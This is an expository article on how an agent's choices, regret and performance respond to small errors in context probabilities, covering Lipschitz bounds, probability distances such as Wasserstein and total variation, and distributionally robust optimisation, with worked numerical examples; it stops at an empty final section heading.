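# How an agent's choices respond to small changes in the probabilities of its circumstances: Lipschitz bounds and their limits

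## What a robustness claim says about an agent

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. It seldom knows every fact that affects the result of its choice, so it assigns probabilities to the circumstances it might be in and acts on those. These estimates are nearly always slightly wrong. A robustness claim about an agent is, roughly, a claim that such small errors do little harm. One common way to make the claim exact is a Lipschitz bound, an inequality that limits how far an output can move when its input moves by a given amount. How useful the bound is depends on which output it limits. The output might be the agent's action, the utility the agent loses by acting on wrong probabilities, or how well the agent does after conditions have changed. A bound on one of these can hold while a bound on another fails badly.

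### Expected utility and the context distribution

The standard account represents a choice as a table. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives one for a person deciding whether to live on a boat for a year. The rows are the actions (go or stay), the columns are states of the world (the boat is seaworthy or it is not), and each cell holds a utility, a number for how much the person values that outcome. Going has a utility of 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not. Staying has a utility of 100 either way. The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities, each weighted by the probability of its state. Under this account, the agent should choose an action with the highest expected utility. If the boat is equally likely to be seaworthy or not, going has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is more than the 100 for staying, so the person should go.

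A state in this sense is a context: the circumstances in which the agent acts, which it may not fully observe. The probabilities of all the contexts together make up the context distribution, P. Writing u(a, c) for the utility of action a in context c, the expected utility is

EU(a) = Σ P(c) · u(a, c), summed over every context c.

P can stand for the agent's beliefs or for how often the contexts actually occur. The formula looks the same in both cases, which causes a lot of confusion about robustness. A decision function maps a context distribution, along with anything the agent observes, to an action or to probabilities of actions.

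Utilities have no natural unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Decision Theory* explains that they fix only the relative sizes of the differences between outcomes, so multiplying them all by a positive number or adding a constant to them all changes no preference. A loss of 0.1 is therefore large or small only relative to something else. A natural comparison is with the range, the difference between the highest and lowest utility over all contexts.

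The table also needs the right columns. Thoma thinks the two-column version of the boat problem leaves out far too much, including money. Thoma also reports a test from the decision theorist James M. Joyce, by which an agent may rationally use a coarse table if it has good reason to think that a complete one would lead to the same choice. Robustness claims also depend on which contexts are listed, because a perturbation, meaning a change from one context distribution to a nearby one, shifts probability only among those contexts. A bound on its effect therefore doesn't cover any context left off the list.

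### An example with two actions

Suppose an agent has a task to do on a system that is probably in order (the routine context) but may have a hidden fault. The agent can proceed at once or check for a fault first. Let p be the probability of a fault.

| | Routine | Fault | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | −90 | 10 − 100p |
| Check first | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Proceeding yields 10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p, which equals 5 when p = 0.05. The agent should proceed when p is below 0.05 and check when p is above it. The probability at which the best action changes is called the decision threshold.

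Software has worked this way for decades. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar. Each option's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against this probability. The best option changes where two lines cross, and the crossing points depend on the stakes. Horvitz notes that an unwanted interruption is worse when the user is absorbed in other work, so the program should then act only at a higher probability. Similarly, if the agent in the table lost 190 instead of 90 from a fault, its threshold would fall from 0.05 to 0.025. An outsider can also infer a threshold from behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) does this for language models by estimating the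 probability at which each model is as likely to act as not.

A small increase in p, from 0.049 to 0.051, crosses the threshold and switches the agent from proceeding to checking. At 0.049, proceeding is worth 5.1 and checking is worth 5. At 0.051, proceeding is worth 4.9 and checking is still worth 5. The best attainable expected utility therefore falls only from 5.1 to 5, even though the action changes completely. If the agent had proceeded anyway at 0.051, it would have lost 0.1 in expected utility, a thousandth of the range of 100 between its best and worst results from proceeding.

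The Lipschitz condition puts this contrast into numbers. A function f of the context distribution satisfies it if there is a fixed number L such that

distance between f(P) and f(Q) ≤ L × distance between P and Q

for every pair of distributions P and Q. The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant. Distances between distributions come in several kinds, but with only two contexts the difference between two values of p will do. The best attainable expected utility has a Lipschitz constant of 100, since it falls by 100 per unit of p below the threshold and stays at 5 above it. The action has none. Count proceeding as 1 and checking as 0: between 0.049 and 0.051 the output changes by 1 and the input by 0.002, a ratio of 500. Between 0.0499 and 0.0501 the ratio is 5,000, and closer pairs push it as high as one likes. So the same agent, with the same utilities, is Lipschitz in what it can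 expect to get and not in what it does.

### Changed beliefs and a changed world

"The probability of a fault changed" can mean that the agent revised its estimate while the system stayed the same, or that faults became more common without the agent noticing. A revised estimate may change the agent's action. An unnoticed change in the system leaves the action the same, because the decision function receives the same input, but that action now has different results. In the table, the estimate and the true frequency both start at 0.01, and either or both rise to 0.10. Regret, in the last column, is the expected utility lost by taking the chosen action instead of the best one, calculated with the true frequency.

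| Believed p | True p | Action | Expected utility earned | Best available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | Proceed | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | Check first | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | Proceed | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | Check first | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The agent loses the most in the row where the world changed but its action stayed the same. When its beliefs change along with the world, its action changes too, which is how it avoids regret.

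A Lipschitz bound on the decision function covers only changes in the agent's beliefs, not changes in the true frequencies. *Contextual Decision Making* (2026) contains a recent example for agents that choose a quantity instead of picking from a short list. If the cost is strongly convex in the decision, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount, then the best decision is a Lipschitz function of the probabilities used to make it. An agent that sets the thoroughness of its check on a sliding scale might meet that condition, but the agent with two actions does not.

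The usual guarantee for a changed world comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann survey in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024). They start from the problem that a decision tuned to one assumed distribution can be sensitive to errors in it, an effect that several fields have described under names such as the optimizer's curse and overfitting. The remedy is to judge each decision by its worst expected loss over a set of distributions, often all those within a chosen radius of a reference distribution estimated from past data. Suppose the agent's reference value is p = 0.04 and it wants protection against any true value from 0.02 to 0.06. An agent that relied on 0.04 alone would proceed, which is worth 6 at that value. In the worst case, p = 0.06, proceeding is worth only 4, so the cautious agent checks and secures 5 wherever in the interval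 the true value lies. There is generally no guarantee for distributions outside the set. The method also doesn't make the agent's choice change more gradually. With the same radius of 0.02, the cautious agent's choice still flips abruptly when its reference value crosses 0.03.

Regret bounds concern the mismatch between an agent's beliefs and the truth, whether the beliefs or the truth changed. The most ambitious bounds require the agent to keep choosing well as the world changes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent that knows what has changed and must choose well without retraining. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment, and who cannot experiment on them to learn its effects. They prove that an agent whose regret stays low across a large enough set of such changes must have learned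 an approximate causal model of its environment. The proof covers only tasks in which the decision does not affect the environment, and it needs a very large set of changes. Even so, the result differs substantially from a Lipschitz condition, which an agent can satisfy without knowing anything, since an agent that always checks has a constant of zero.

### When the probabilities matter at all

Some agents can choose well without knowing the context distribution. If one action is best in every context, the agent can take it and ignore p. Richens and Everitt show that an agent can also ignore p if it observes everything that affects its utility and is free to choose any action in each case. For example, if a warning light is on exactly when there is a fault, proceeding when the light is off and checking when it is on is optimal for every p, so errors in the agent's beliefs about p do no harm.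 Its average payoff, 10 − 5p, still falls as faults become more frequent, because the agent earns less when there is a fault even if it chooses correctly.

When the light is imperfect, the right response to it depends on how probable the agent thought a fault was before it looked. Suppose the light comes on in nine out of ten faults and in one out of ten routine contexts. If faults occur once in a hundred tasks, the probability of a fault when the light is on is about 8%, and the agent should check. If they occur four times in a thousand, the probability is about 3.5%, and it should proceed. With no light at all, the original table applies.

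Limits on the agent's rule have a similar effect, even where the agent can see everything. Kallus (2019), in *More Efficient Policy Learning via Optimal Retargeting*, studies how the best policy, or rule from observed features to actions, changes when the contexts are weighted differently. If any rule is allowed, it does not change, because the best rule picks the best action in each context separately. In practice designers restrict the choice, for example to small decision trees that people can read, or to rules that ignore a person's ethnicity. Kallus proves that reweighting still makes no difference as long as the restricted class contains a rule that is best in every context. Otherwise, the rule must do worse in some contexts to do better in others, and which rule is best depends on how probable the contexts are. An operator who can see which machines in a fleet are faulty, but must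 choose one setting for all of them, faces the decision threshold of 0.05 again, with p now the share of faulty machines.

### Stable action, small loss, reliable performance

*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) proposes that any robustness claim should name a target that is meant to stay stable, a modifier that may change, the domain of changes allowed, and a tolerance for how far the target may move. A Lipschitz bound fits this form, with a tolerance that grows in proportion to the change in the modifier. Specifying these four parts for an agent that acts on probabilities gives at least three claims.

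In a claim of stable action, the target is the action and the modifier is the agent's beliefs. Stable action is useful to someone who has to predict the agent, or who tested it under one set of beliefs and hopes the results carry over to slightly different ones. The agent in the example acts stably when p is well away from the threshold of 0.05, but not at the threshold.

A claim of small loss is about regret, and it can hold even when the choice itself is unstable. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) reports such a case in a choice among screening schedules. Very small changes to the probabilities altered which schedule was best, yet similar schedules had nearly the same expected loss. Analysts who check only whether the best choice changes may therefore overestimate how much is at stake. In *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, Felli and Hazen (1999) reexamined a published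 comparison of treatments for a throat cancer, in which the best plan was worth 108 quality-adjusted weeks of life. The original analysts had judged the plan sensitive to five quantities because plausible values of each could change the decision. Felli and Hazen instead calculated how much a decision-maker would gain, on average, by learning a quantity exactly before choosing. That gain is the chance that the knowledge would change the choice, multiplied by the average benefit when it does. For each of the five, it was less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks. The quantity with the highest figure was not among the five, and learning all the quantities together was worth about 6 weeks, so the joint loss from not knowing them was not negligible even though the individual losses were small. The figures depend on probability distributions that Felli and Hazen partly had to supply themselves, but they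 also report more generally that conventional analyses tend to overstate sensitivity.

A claim of reliable performance concerns what the agent earns when the true frequencies change, which is usually what people care about once a system is in use. Freiesleben and Grote cite a model that diagnosed diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because the clinics were poorly lit. Low regret would not have been enough to make it reliable, since even the best possible reading of a dark photograph may be bad. Reliability does not guarantee low regret either. The agent that always checks earns 5 whatever the frequency of faults, but when there are no faults it gives up half of what it could have earned.

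## Choosing how to measure a small change

A Lipschitz constant is a ratio of two distances, so it changes whenever either distance does. The definition in *Lipschitz MDPs*, a set of lecture notes updated in March 2026, specifies one distance for inputs and another for outputs. Changing the unit also changes the constant. Suppose the agent in the earlier example loses 10 for every hour it takes to repair a fault, so that proceeding is worth 10 − 10h when the repair takes h hours. A ten-hour repair then gives the −90 in the table. The utility of proceeding has a Lipschitz constant of 10 if we measure contexts in hours and one-sixth if we measure them in minutes. To interpret either number, we need to know how large a change to expect in the same unit.

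With two contexts, the difference between two values of p was enough to measure a change. With more contexts, probability can move in many ways, and different distances measure different aspects of that movement. Suppose a task has no fault with probability 0.95, a minor fault (one hour to repair) with probability 0.04, and a major fault (ten hours) with probability 0.01. The average repair time is 0.14 hours, so proceeding has an expected utility of 8.6.

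### Four distances

**Total variation distance** is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For a list of contexts, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. If 2% of the probability moves from "no fault" to either "minor fault" or "major fault", the total variation distance is 0.02, but the expected utility of proceeding falls by 0.2 for the minor fault and by 2 for the major fault.

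**Wasserstein distance** depends on where the probability moves. It needs a ground distance between contexts, here the difference in repair time. Kuhn and colleagues compare the two distributions to two piles of sand. A transport plan lists how much sand to move from each place to each other place. To score a plan, multiply each amount moved by its ground distance and add up the results. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the lowest score any plan can achieve. Moving 2% of the probability to "minor fault" gives a distance of 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 hours, and moving it to "major fault" gives 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 hours. With only two contexts, the Wasserstein distance is the difference in p times the ground distance between the contexts, so it differs from total variation only by a constant factor.

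**Prokhorov distance** is the smallest number r for which some transport plan moves at most a share r of the probability further than r. It is 0.02 for both shifts, because the contexts are all at least an hour apart, so the whole 2% moves further than r. Since r is both a share of probability and a number of hours, the distance depends on the unit of time. In *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) use two numbers instead: ρ limits the share of probability that may move any distance, and ε limits how far the rest may move. They prove that every shift within these limits is equivalent to moving each context by at most ε and then changing the distribution by at most ρ in total variation.

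**Kullback-Leibler divergence** (KL) depends on ratios of probabilities. For a new distribution Q and an old one P it is

KL(Q, P) = Σ Q(c) · log(Q(c) / P(c)), summed over every context c.

The KL divergence is about 0.0045 for the shift to minor faults and 0.0132 for the shift to major faults. The second figure is higher because major faults become three times as common, while minor faults become only 1.5 times as common. Repair times do not affect it. KL is also not a true distance, since swapping P and Q changes the result, here from 0.0132 to 0.0092.

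Shen, Xu and Zavlanos (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, use artificial data on patients' risk to illustrate differences that KL does not capture. Two new populations both have a KL of 0.21 from the original, but their Wasserstein distances from it, calculated with squared differences in risk, are 2.07 and 1.42. The more distant population has fewer high-risk patients and is easier to treat, so a population at a larger distance is not necessarily worse for the agent.

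### Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality

Wasserstein distance is useful for Lipschitz bounds because of a theorem about expectations. If a function f of the context has Lipschitz constant L with respect to the ground distance, then for any two context distributions P and Q

|E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ L × W₁(P, Q),

where E_P[f] is the average of f under P and W₁ is the 1-Wasserstein distance. To see why, follow the sand. A grain that moves a distance d changes f by at most L × d, so the average of f changes by at most L times the average distance moved. This holds for every transport plan, including the cheapest.

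By Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, W₁ equals the largest difference in expectation that any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can have, so no smaller distance would bound the difference for all such functions. Kuhn and colleagues explain the duality with a carrier who offers to buy the sand where it lies and sell it back where the owner wants it, at prices that never cost the owner more than moving it directly. The carrier's largest possible profit equals the owner's lowest possible transport cost. In the example, proceeding loses exactly 10 per hour, so the bound is exact for both shifts: 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 and 10 × 0.2 = 2.

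Xu and Zhang (2021), in *Quantitative Statistical Robustness in Distributionally Robust Optimization Models*, describe a more general way to define the distance between P and Q, as the largest difference in expectation over a chosen class of functions. Functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 give the Wasserstein distance, and functions with values between 0 and 1 give total variation. This suggests choosing a distance based on what we know about the utility. If we know only its range, R, expected utility can change by at most R times the total variation distance. If we also know that utility changes gradually from one context to the next, the Wasserstein bound may be much tighter.

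Utility can change abruptly. Suppose a contract adds a penalty of 50 for any repair longer than five hours. A repair that takes 5.001 hours instead of 5 then costs an extra 50, so the utility has no finite Lipschitz constant. This makes the Wasserstein bound useless, but the total variation bound still holds.

### Where the distances disagree

The table compares four shifts from the same starting distribution. Two are described above. In another, a slower tool adds 0.001 hours (3.6 seconds) of work to every task. In the last, 1% of the probability moves from "no fault" to a new kind of fault that takes 1,000 hours to repair. KL is the divergence of the new distribution from the old one.

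| Shift | Total variation | Wasserstein (hours) | Prokhorov | KL | Utility lost by proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% moves to minor fault | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0045 | 0.2 |
| 2% moves to major fault | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0132 | 2 |
| Every task takes 0.001 hours longer | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | infinite | 0.01 |
| 1% moves to a 1,000-hour fault | 0.01 | 10 | 0.01 | infinite | 100 |

The slower tool hardly affects the agent, but it gives the old contexts zero probability, so total variation takes its maximum value of 1. The 1,000-hour fault has the smallest total variation in the table and by far the largest loss. The total variation bound still holds for that fault, because the range of utility is now 10,000 and 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. But severity enters the bound only through the range, so an analyst who kept using the old range of 100 would put the loss at no more than 1.

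Gibbs and Su (2002) show in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* that, for a finite list of contexts, the Wasserstein distance is at least the total variation times the shortest ground distance between two contexts, and at most the total variation times the longest. For the three original contexts, these ground distances are 1 and 10 hours, and the first two rows of the table reach the two limits. So for a short list of clearly separate contexts, the choice between total variation and Wasserstein distance may not matter much. If contexts can be arbitrarily close together or far apart, the two measures can differ by any factor. Gibbs and Su cite an example in which a share 1/n of the probability moves a distance n. As n grows, the total variation and Prokhorov distances shrink to zero, but the Wasserstein distance stays at 1.

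Total variation is at most the square root of half the KL, so a small KL guarantees a small total variation. But the KL can be infinite even when total variation is small, as with the 1,000-hour fault.

The two-number version of Prokhorov distance handles both awkward cases. The slower tool needs ε = 0.001 and ρ = 0, and the 1,000-hour fault needs ε = 0 and ρ = 0.01. If utility has Lipschitz constant L and range R, its expectation changes by at most L × ε + R × ρ, which gives the correct losses of 0.01 and 100. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same two numbers for safe planning. If the planner needs an error margin that covers 90% of prediction errors after the shift, for example, and ρ is 0.05, it starts with a margin that covers 95% of errors in the original environment and widens it by the most that a move of size ε could add to any error.

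### Which contexts count as similar

Choosing total variation also means choosing a ground distance. Kuhn and colleagues show that total variation is the Wasserstein distance when any two different contexts are 1 apart, however alike they are. With any other ground distance, the analyst has to decide which contexts are similar, and this can be the hardest part.

For example, two commands to delete a folder may differ by one character, though one deletes test files and the other deletes a live database. If the ground distance counts differing characters, the two contexts are close together, and the utility of running the command has a very large Lipschitz constant. If the distance reflects the damage done, the contexts are far apart and the constant is modest, but a shift from one to the other counts as large. Both approaches give a valid bound. It would be a mistake to measure the shift by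 appearance but calculate the constant from damage. *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Luong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about medicine. Two changes in a patient's state can be the same size numerically and have very different clinical consequences, so the paper's method lets the analyst set the transport cost of each change.

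A limit on KL can rule out contexts that are missing from the data. Suppose faults occur in 1% of tasks and an analyst estimates the context distribution from 50 tasks. There is about a 60% chance that the sample contains no faults, which makes the estimated probability of a fault zero. Any distribution that includes faults, including the true one, then has an infinite KL from the estimate. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out that a set of distributions within a given KL of the estimate excludes all of these, however large the radius. For this reason, *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) recommends Wasserstein sets for rare events. Kuhn and colleagues' reversed KL, which swaps the two distributions in the formula, allows new contexts, so it also avoids the infinity here.

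Any of these alternatives lets a change in probabilities assign positive probability to a context the agent has never encountered. The analyst still needs to know or bound the utility of each action in that context.

### Changes in what an action leads to

The distances so far compare only how often contexts occur, but what an action leads to within a context can also change. In the version with two contexts, suppose 4% of tasks have a fault, and a shortage of spare parts increases the repair time from 10 hours to 20. The expected utility of proceeding falls from 6 to 2, so the agent should switch to checking, which is worth 5. But faults are as common as before, so every distance between the old and new context distributions is zero.

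An analyst could avoid this by treating the repair time as part of the context, as the example with minor and major faults did. The shortage would then be a change in the context distribution. What to count as context is partly a matter of convenience, but a guarantee has to cover the shortage either as a change in the context or as a change outside it.

Research on contextual bandits often treats changes in contexts separately from changes in payoffs. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees a context, picks an action and learns the payoff of that action only. Shen and colleagues give contexts and payoffs separate Wasserstein radii, and they cite an argument that treating both changes as one joint shift can make the result too cautious. Luong and colleagues extend this to general transport costs. To evaluate a policy, their method first finds the lowest average payoff within the payoff radius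 for each action in each context. It then uses these payoffs to find the context distribution within the context radius that gives the policy its lowest overall average.

They tested the method on data from a trial that had randomly assigned 19,435 stroke patients to combinations of aspirin and heparin, a blood thinner. Age (under 70 or not) and consciousness (full or impaired) defined four contexts, and the payoff was 1 if the patient was alive and independent after six months. They trained the method on most of the countries in the trial and evaluated its policy on four others.

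Tuning on the training countries led to a payoff radius of 0.05, which allows the share of good outcomes to be 5 percentage points lower for any treatment in any group. The context radius was 0.293, with the ground distance between two patients equal to the share of two attributes, age group and consciousness, on which they differ. That allows 29.3% of patients to change in both attributes, or about 59% to change in one. This radius was larger than needed to cover the four test countries, whose total variation distances from the training data ranged from 0.031 to 0.187.

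The estimated share of good outcomes in the test countries was 43.4%, against 36.3% for the same method with both radii set to zero. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 1.2 to 11.5 percentage points. This is decent evidence that allowing for shifts helped, but the comparison sets both radii to zero at once, so we can't tell which one mattered.

As with the reweighting that Kallus studied, the context radius affects which policy the method selects only if the policy is constrained. In the stroke test, Luong and colleagues capped the average use of heparin at 30%, which forced a trade-off between groups of patients. Their theoretical guarantee also requires every context on the list to have had positive probability when the data were collected, because the worst case can shift probability to any context and the method needs some evidence about payoffs there.

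### Which distance for which worry

The suggestions below are for an agent that acts on its probabilities without first updating them on evidence. Updating can turn an error that is small in total variation or Prokhorov distance into a large one, a problem known as Bayesian brittleness.

| Worry | Suitable measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A small share of the data, or of future tasks, may come from an unknown source | Total variation | If the share is at most r, the distance is at most r, and a bound needs only the range of utility. |
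| Circumstances may drift slightly, with gradual effects on utility | Wasserstein | Small moves count as small. The ground distance should reflect consequences, and the bound fails if utility jumps. |
| Most contexts may drift slightly while a few tasks become completely different | Prokhorov with two numbers | Each change has its own limit. Setting ρ to zero covers an adversary who can alter every input by at most ε. |
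| Known contexts may become several times more or less common | Kullback-Leibler | It responds to ratios and adds up across independent tasks, but it is infinite if a context of probability zero appears. |
| An action may lead to different results in the same context | A separate radius for outcomes | The context distribution may not change at all. |

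## Bounding the loss from slightly wrong probabilities

Once we have chosen a distance, a bound on regret takes only a few lines. Suppose an agent believes that the context distribution is Q and takes the action a that is best under Q. The true distribution is P, under which the best action is b. For each context c, let

d(c) = u(b, c) − u(a, c)

be the amount by which b beats a in that context. Then:

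1. The regret is E_P[d], by definition.
2. E_Q[d] ≤ 0, because a is best under Q.
3. So the regret is at most E_P[d] − E_Q[d].
4. This is the change in the average of one function when Q is replaced by P, so it is at most the range of d times the total variation distance. It is also at most the Lipschitz constant of d times the 1-Wasserstein distance.

In the running example, suppose an agent puts the probability of a fault at 0.049 when it is actually 0.051. The agent proceeds, but checking would have been better. Checking is better than proceeding by 95 if there is a fault and worse by 5 if there isn't, so d has a range of 100. The total variation distance is 0.002, which gives a bound of 0.2. The actual regret, as shown earlier, is 0.1.

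The bound is twice the regret because step 3 drops the lead of 0.1 that proceeding had under the agent's own beliefs. Subtracting that lead from 0.2 gives the exact regret. When there is no lead, the regret can equal the bound. For example, if the agent believes the probability is 0.05, where the two actions tie, and proceeds when the true probability is 0.052, its regret is 0.2.

We rarely know which action is best under P, so we have to use the largest range of d over all pairs of actions. If the agent only finds an action within η of the best under Q, step 2 becomes E_Q[d] ≤ η and the bound grows by η.

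The bound on the loss depends on the range of the difference in utility between two actions, which can be much smaller than the range of utility itself. Suppose a power cut would lower the agent's utility by 1,000 whatever it did, and the agent ignores a 1% chance of one. Both actions are worth 10 less than it thinks, but its regret is zero because it would have chosen the same action had it known the correct probability.

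The Wasserstein version helps when every context changes slightly, as with the slower tool that adds 0.001 hours to every task. When a repair takes h hours, checking is worth 10h − 5 more than proceeding, so the Lipschitz constant of d is 10 per hour. The Wasserstein bound on regret is therefore 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, while the total variation bound is about 100.

### The best attainable utility

Regret compares two actions under one distribution. A planner may also want to know how much the best attainable expected utility, v, differs between two distributions, P and Q. If no action's expected utility changes by more than k, neither does v. This is because, under P, the action that is best under Q still has an expected utility of at least v(Q) − k, and no action has one above v(Q) + k.

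Researchers in stochastic programming, the branch of optimisation for uncertain data, have proved versions of this for much larger problems. Rachev and Römisch (2002), in *Quantitative Stability in Stochastic Programming*, measure the shift with a distance built from the problem's own costs. Römisch and Wets (2007), in *Stability of ε-Approximate Solutions to Convex Stochastic Programs*, use the largest change in expected cost for any decision in a bounded region. They prove that the lowest attainable expected cost changes by no more than this distance if the cost is convex in the decision, the best decisions under P form a bounded set and Q is close enough to P. The set of nearly best decisions also moves gradually in these problems, even where the single best decision jumps.

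The result often appears as |v(P) − v(Q)| ≤ L × W(P, Q), where W is a Wasserstein distance. Peyrouset and Tran (2026), in *Stability of Two-Stage Stochastic Programs Under Problem-Dependent Costs*, note that the usual proofs need a cost that varies gradually with the context. This condition can fail when later decisions come in whole units, such as a number of trucks. They also question whether ordinary distance is the right measure of similarity. In their example, a firm orders 140 units to meet a demand of 150. If demand is 100, the firm pays a little to store the surplus, but if demand is 200, it pays a lot for the shortage. A demand of 150 is therefore a better stand-in for 100 than for 200, although it is equally far from both.

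They propose a transport cost based on regret instead. But regret alone can't bound the change in v, because the power cut above lowers v by 10 without causing any regret. One cost they discuss adds a multiple of the ordinary distance, which can cover such cases if the multiple is large enough.

### How fast the worst case grows

A Lipschitz constant covers shifts of every size, so it may be pessimistic about small ones. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, calculate the effect of a small shift directly. Let f(x, a) be the loss from action a in context x, where x is a number or a list of numbers. Let V(δ) be the lowest worst-case expected loss that any action can achieve when the true distribution may be anywhere within distance δ of P. Their formula is

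V(δ) ≈ V(0) + δ × (E_P[ |∇f(x, a*)|^q ])^(1/q).

The action a* is the best one under P, and ∇f is the slope of its loss with respect to the context x. If several actions tie, the formula uses the one that gives the smallest result. The distance is the p-Wasserstein distance with p > 1, which is the p-th root of the average of the distances moved, each raised to the power p. The exponent q is p/(p − 1). When p = 2, q is also 2, and the multiplier of δ is the root-mean-square slope. The loss must be differentiable in x, and its slope must not grow too fast for large x.

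For example, suppose an agent must estimate a number x and loses the square of its error. Its best estimate, a, is the mean of x, and its expected loss is the variance, σ². The slope of the loss with respect to x is 2(x − a), which has a root-mean-square value of 2σ. If σ = 10 and δ = 1, the formula gives a worst-case loss of 120, up from 100. The exact figure is (σ + δ)² = 121.

In this example, the worst distribution spreads the values of x away from their mean without changing it. The agent's estimate is still the best, so its regret is zero even though its expected loss has risen by 21. More generally, Bartl and colleagues show that for small δ, an agent gains nothing to first order by switching from a* to a more cautious action.

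How fast the worst-case expected loss grows with the radius depends on the distance used to compare probabilities. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) derives this rate for several other distances. The table gives the largest possible rise in a fixed action's expected loss for a small radius r.

| Distance | Largest rise in expected loss |
|---|---|
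| Total variation | r × range of the loss |
| 1-Wasserstein | r × steepest rise in loss from any context with positive probability to any other |
| 2-Wasserstein | r × root-mean-square slope |
| Kullback-Leibler | √(2r) × standard deviation of the loss |

The total variation row shows that the range bound can't be improved for a fixed action, because the worst shift moves probability from the context with the lowest loss to the one with the highest. With 1-Wasserstein distance, the worst shift uses the whole radius where the loss rises most steeply. With 2-Wasserstein distance, long moves count more heavily, so the worst shift spreads the change over many contexts. The Kullback-Leibler row has no Lipschitz constant because the loss grows with the square root of the radius, so a radius a hundred times smaller reduces the worst loss only tenfold.

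A calculation that varies only the parameters of an assumed model can miss some of this sensitivity. Bartl and colleagues show this for a call option, a contract that pays out if a share price ends above a set level. The usual measure of sensitivity, Vega, assumes that prices follow a log-normal distribution and varies only their volatility. The Wasserstein measure has a similar curve but is higher across the price levels they plot, because it also allows for departures from the log-normal shape.

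### Smooth problems and kinks

The regret bound is linear in the size of the error, but in many problems regret is much smaller. For squared loss, the expected loss of an estimate is the variance plus the square of its distance from the mean, so if the true mean differs from the believed mean by m, the regret is exactly m². At a decision threshold, regret is linear in the error. An agent that believes p is 0.05 and proceeds when p is really 0.05 + m has a regret of 100m. Reducing the error to a tenth reduces regret to a hundredth for squared loss and to a tenth at the threshold.

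A graph of expected utility against p shows why. Each action is a straight line, and the best attainable utility is the upper edge of all the lines. Regret is the vertical distance from the chosen action's line up to this edge. With two actions, the edge has a corner at the threshold, and regret grows at a constant rate past it. With a continuous range of actions, the edge can be a smooth curve tangent to each line, so regret grows with the square of the error.

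Robust optimisation has a general version of this result. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) considers the worst regret over all distributions within δ of a reference distribution. If a single decision is best for the reference, the expected loss curves upward around that decision, and the loss is smooth in the context, then the lowest worst-case regret that any decision can achieve is approximately κδ². Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, cites their finding that regret has no first-order sensitivity at the decision that is best for the reference data.

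For a one-dimensional decision and 2-Wasserstein distance, κ = s²/(2h), where h is the curvature of the expected loss at the best decision and s is the root-mean-square rate at which a change in context alters the slope of the loss with respect to the decision. A shift of size δ can move the best decision by about δs/h, and being that far from the best decision raises the expected loss by about ½h(δs/h)² = δ²s²/(2h). For squared loss, s and h are both 2, so κ is 1. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that for quadratic losses like this one, the formula is exact for every δ and the reference decision always minimises worst-case regret. But κ can be very large when h is small, so second-order regret may not be small at the δ of interest.

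When several decisions tie for the reference distribution, they find that regret is generally linear in δ again and the best choice is the tied decision whose slopes differ least from those of its rivals. The running example behaves similarly if the agent can randomise. At a belief of 0.05, with a true value anywhere from 0.048 to 0.052, either action alone has a worst-case regret of 0.2. Choosing between them with a coin toss halves that to 0.1.

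Another example in the paper has a profit function with a kink. A newsvendor buys papers for 0.1 each and sells them for 2, expecting demand with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The true distribution may be up to 10 away from the expected one in 2-Wasserstein distance, a large shift. The table compares three orders: the best for the expected distribution, the one with the best worst-case profit, and the one with the lowest worst-case regret.

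| Order chosen for | Papers ordered | Worst expected profit | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected distribution | 116.60 | 167.36 | 6.04 |
| Worst-case profit | 111.54 | 167.57 | 8.79 |
| Worst-case regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 3.07 |

An unsold paper costs only 0.1, while a missed sale costs 1.9, so large orders keep regret low. Protecting the worst-case profit raises that profit by 0.21 but also raises the worst-case regret by 2.75. An agent that is "robust" in the usual sense in optimisation may therefore have more regret than one that treats its probabilities as correct.

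### Losses without a limit

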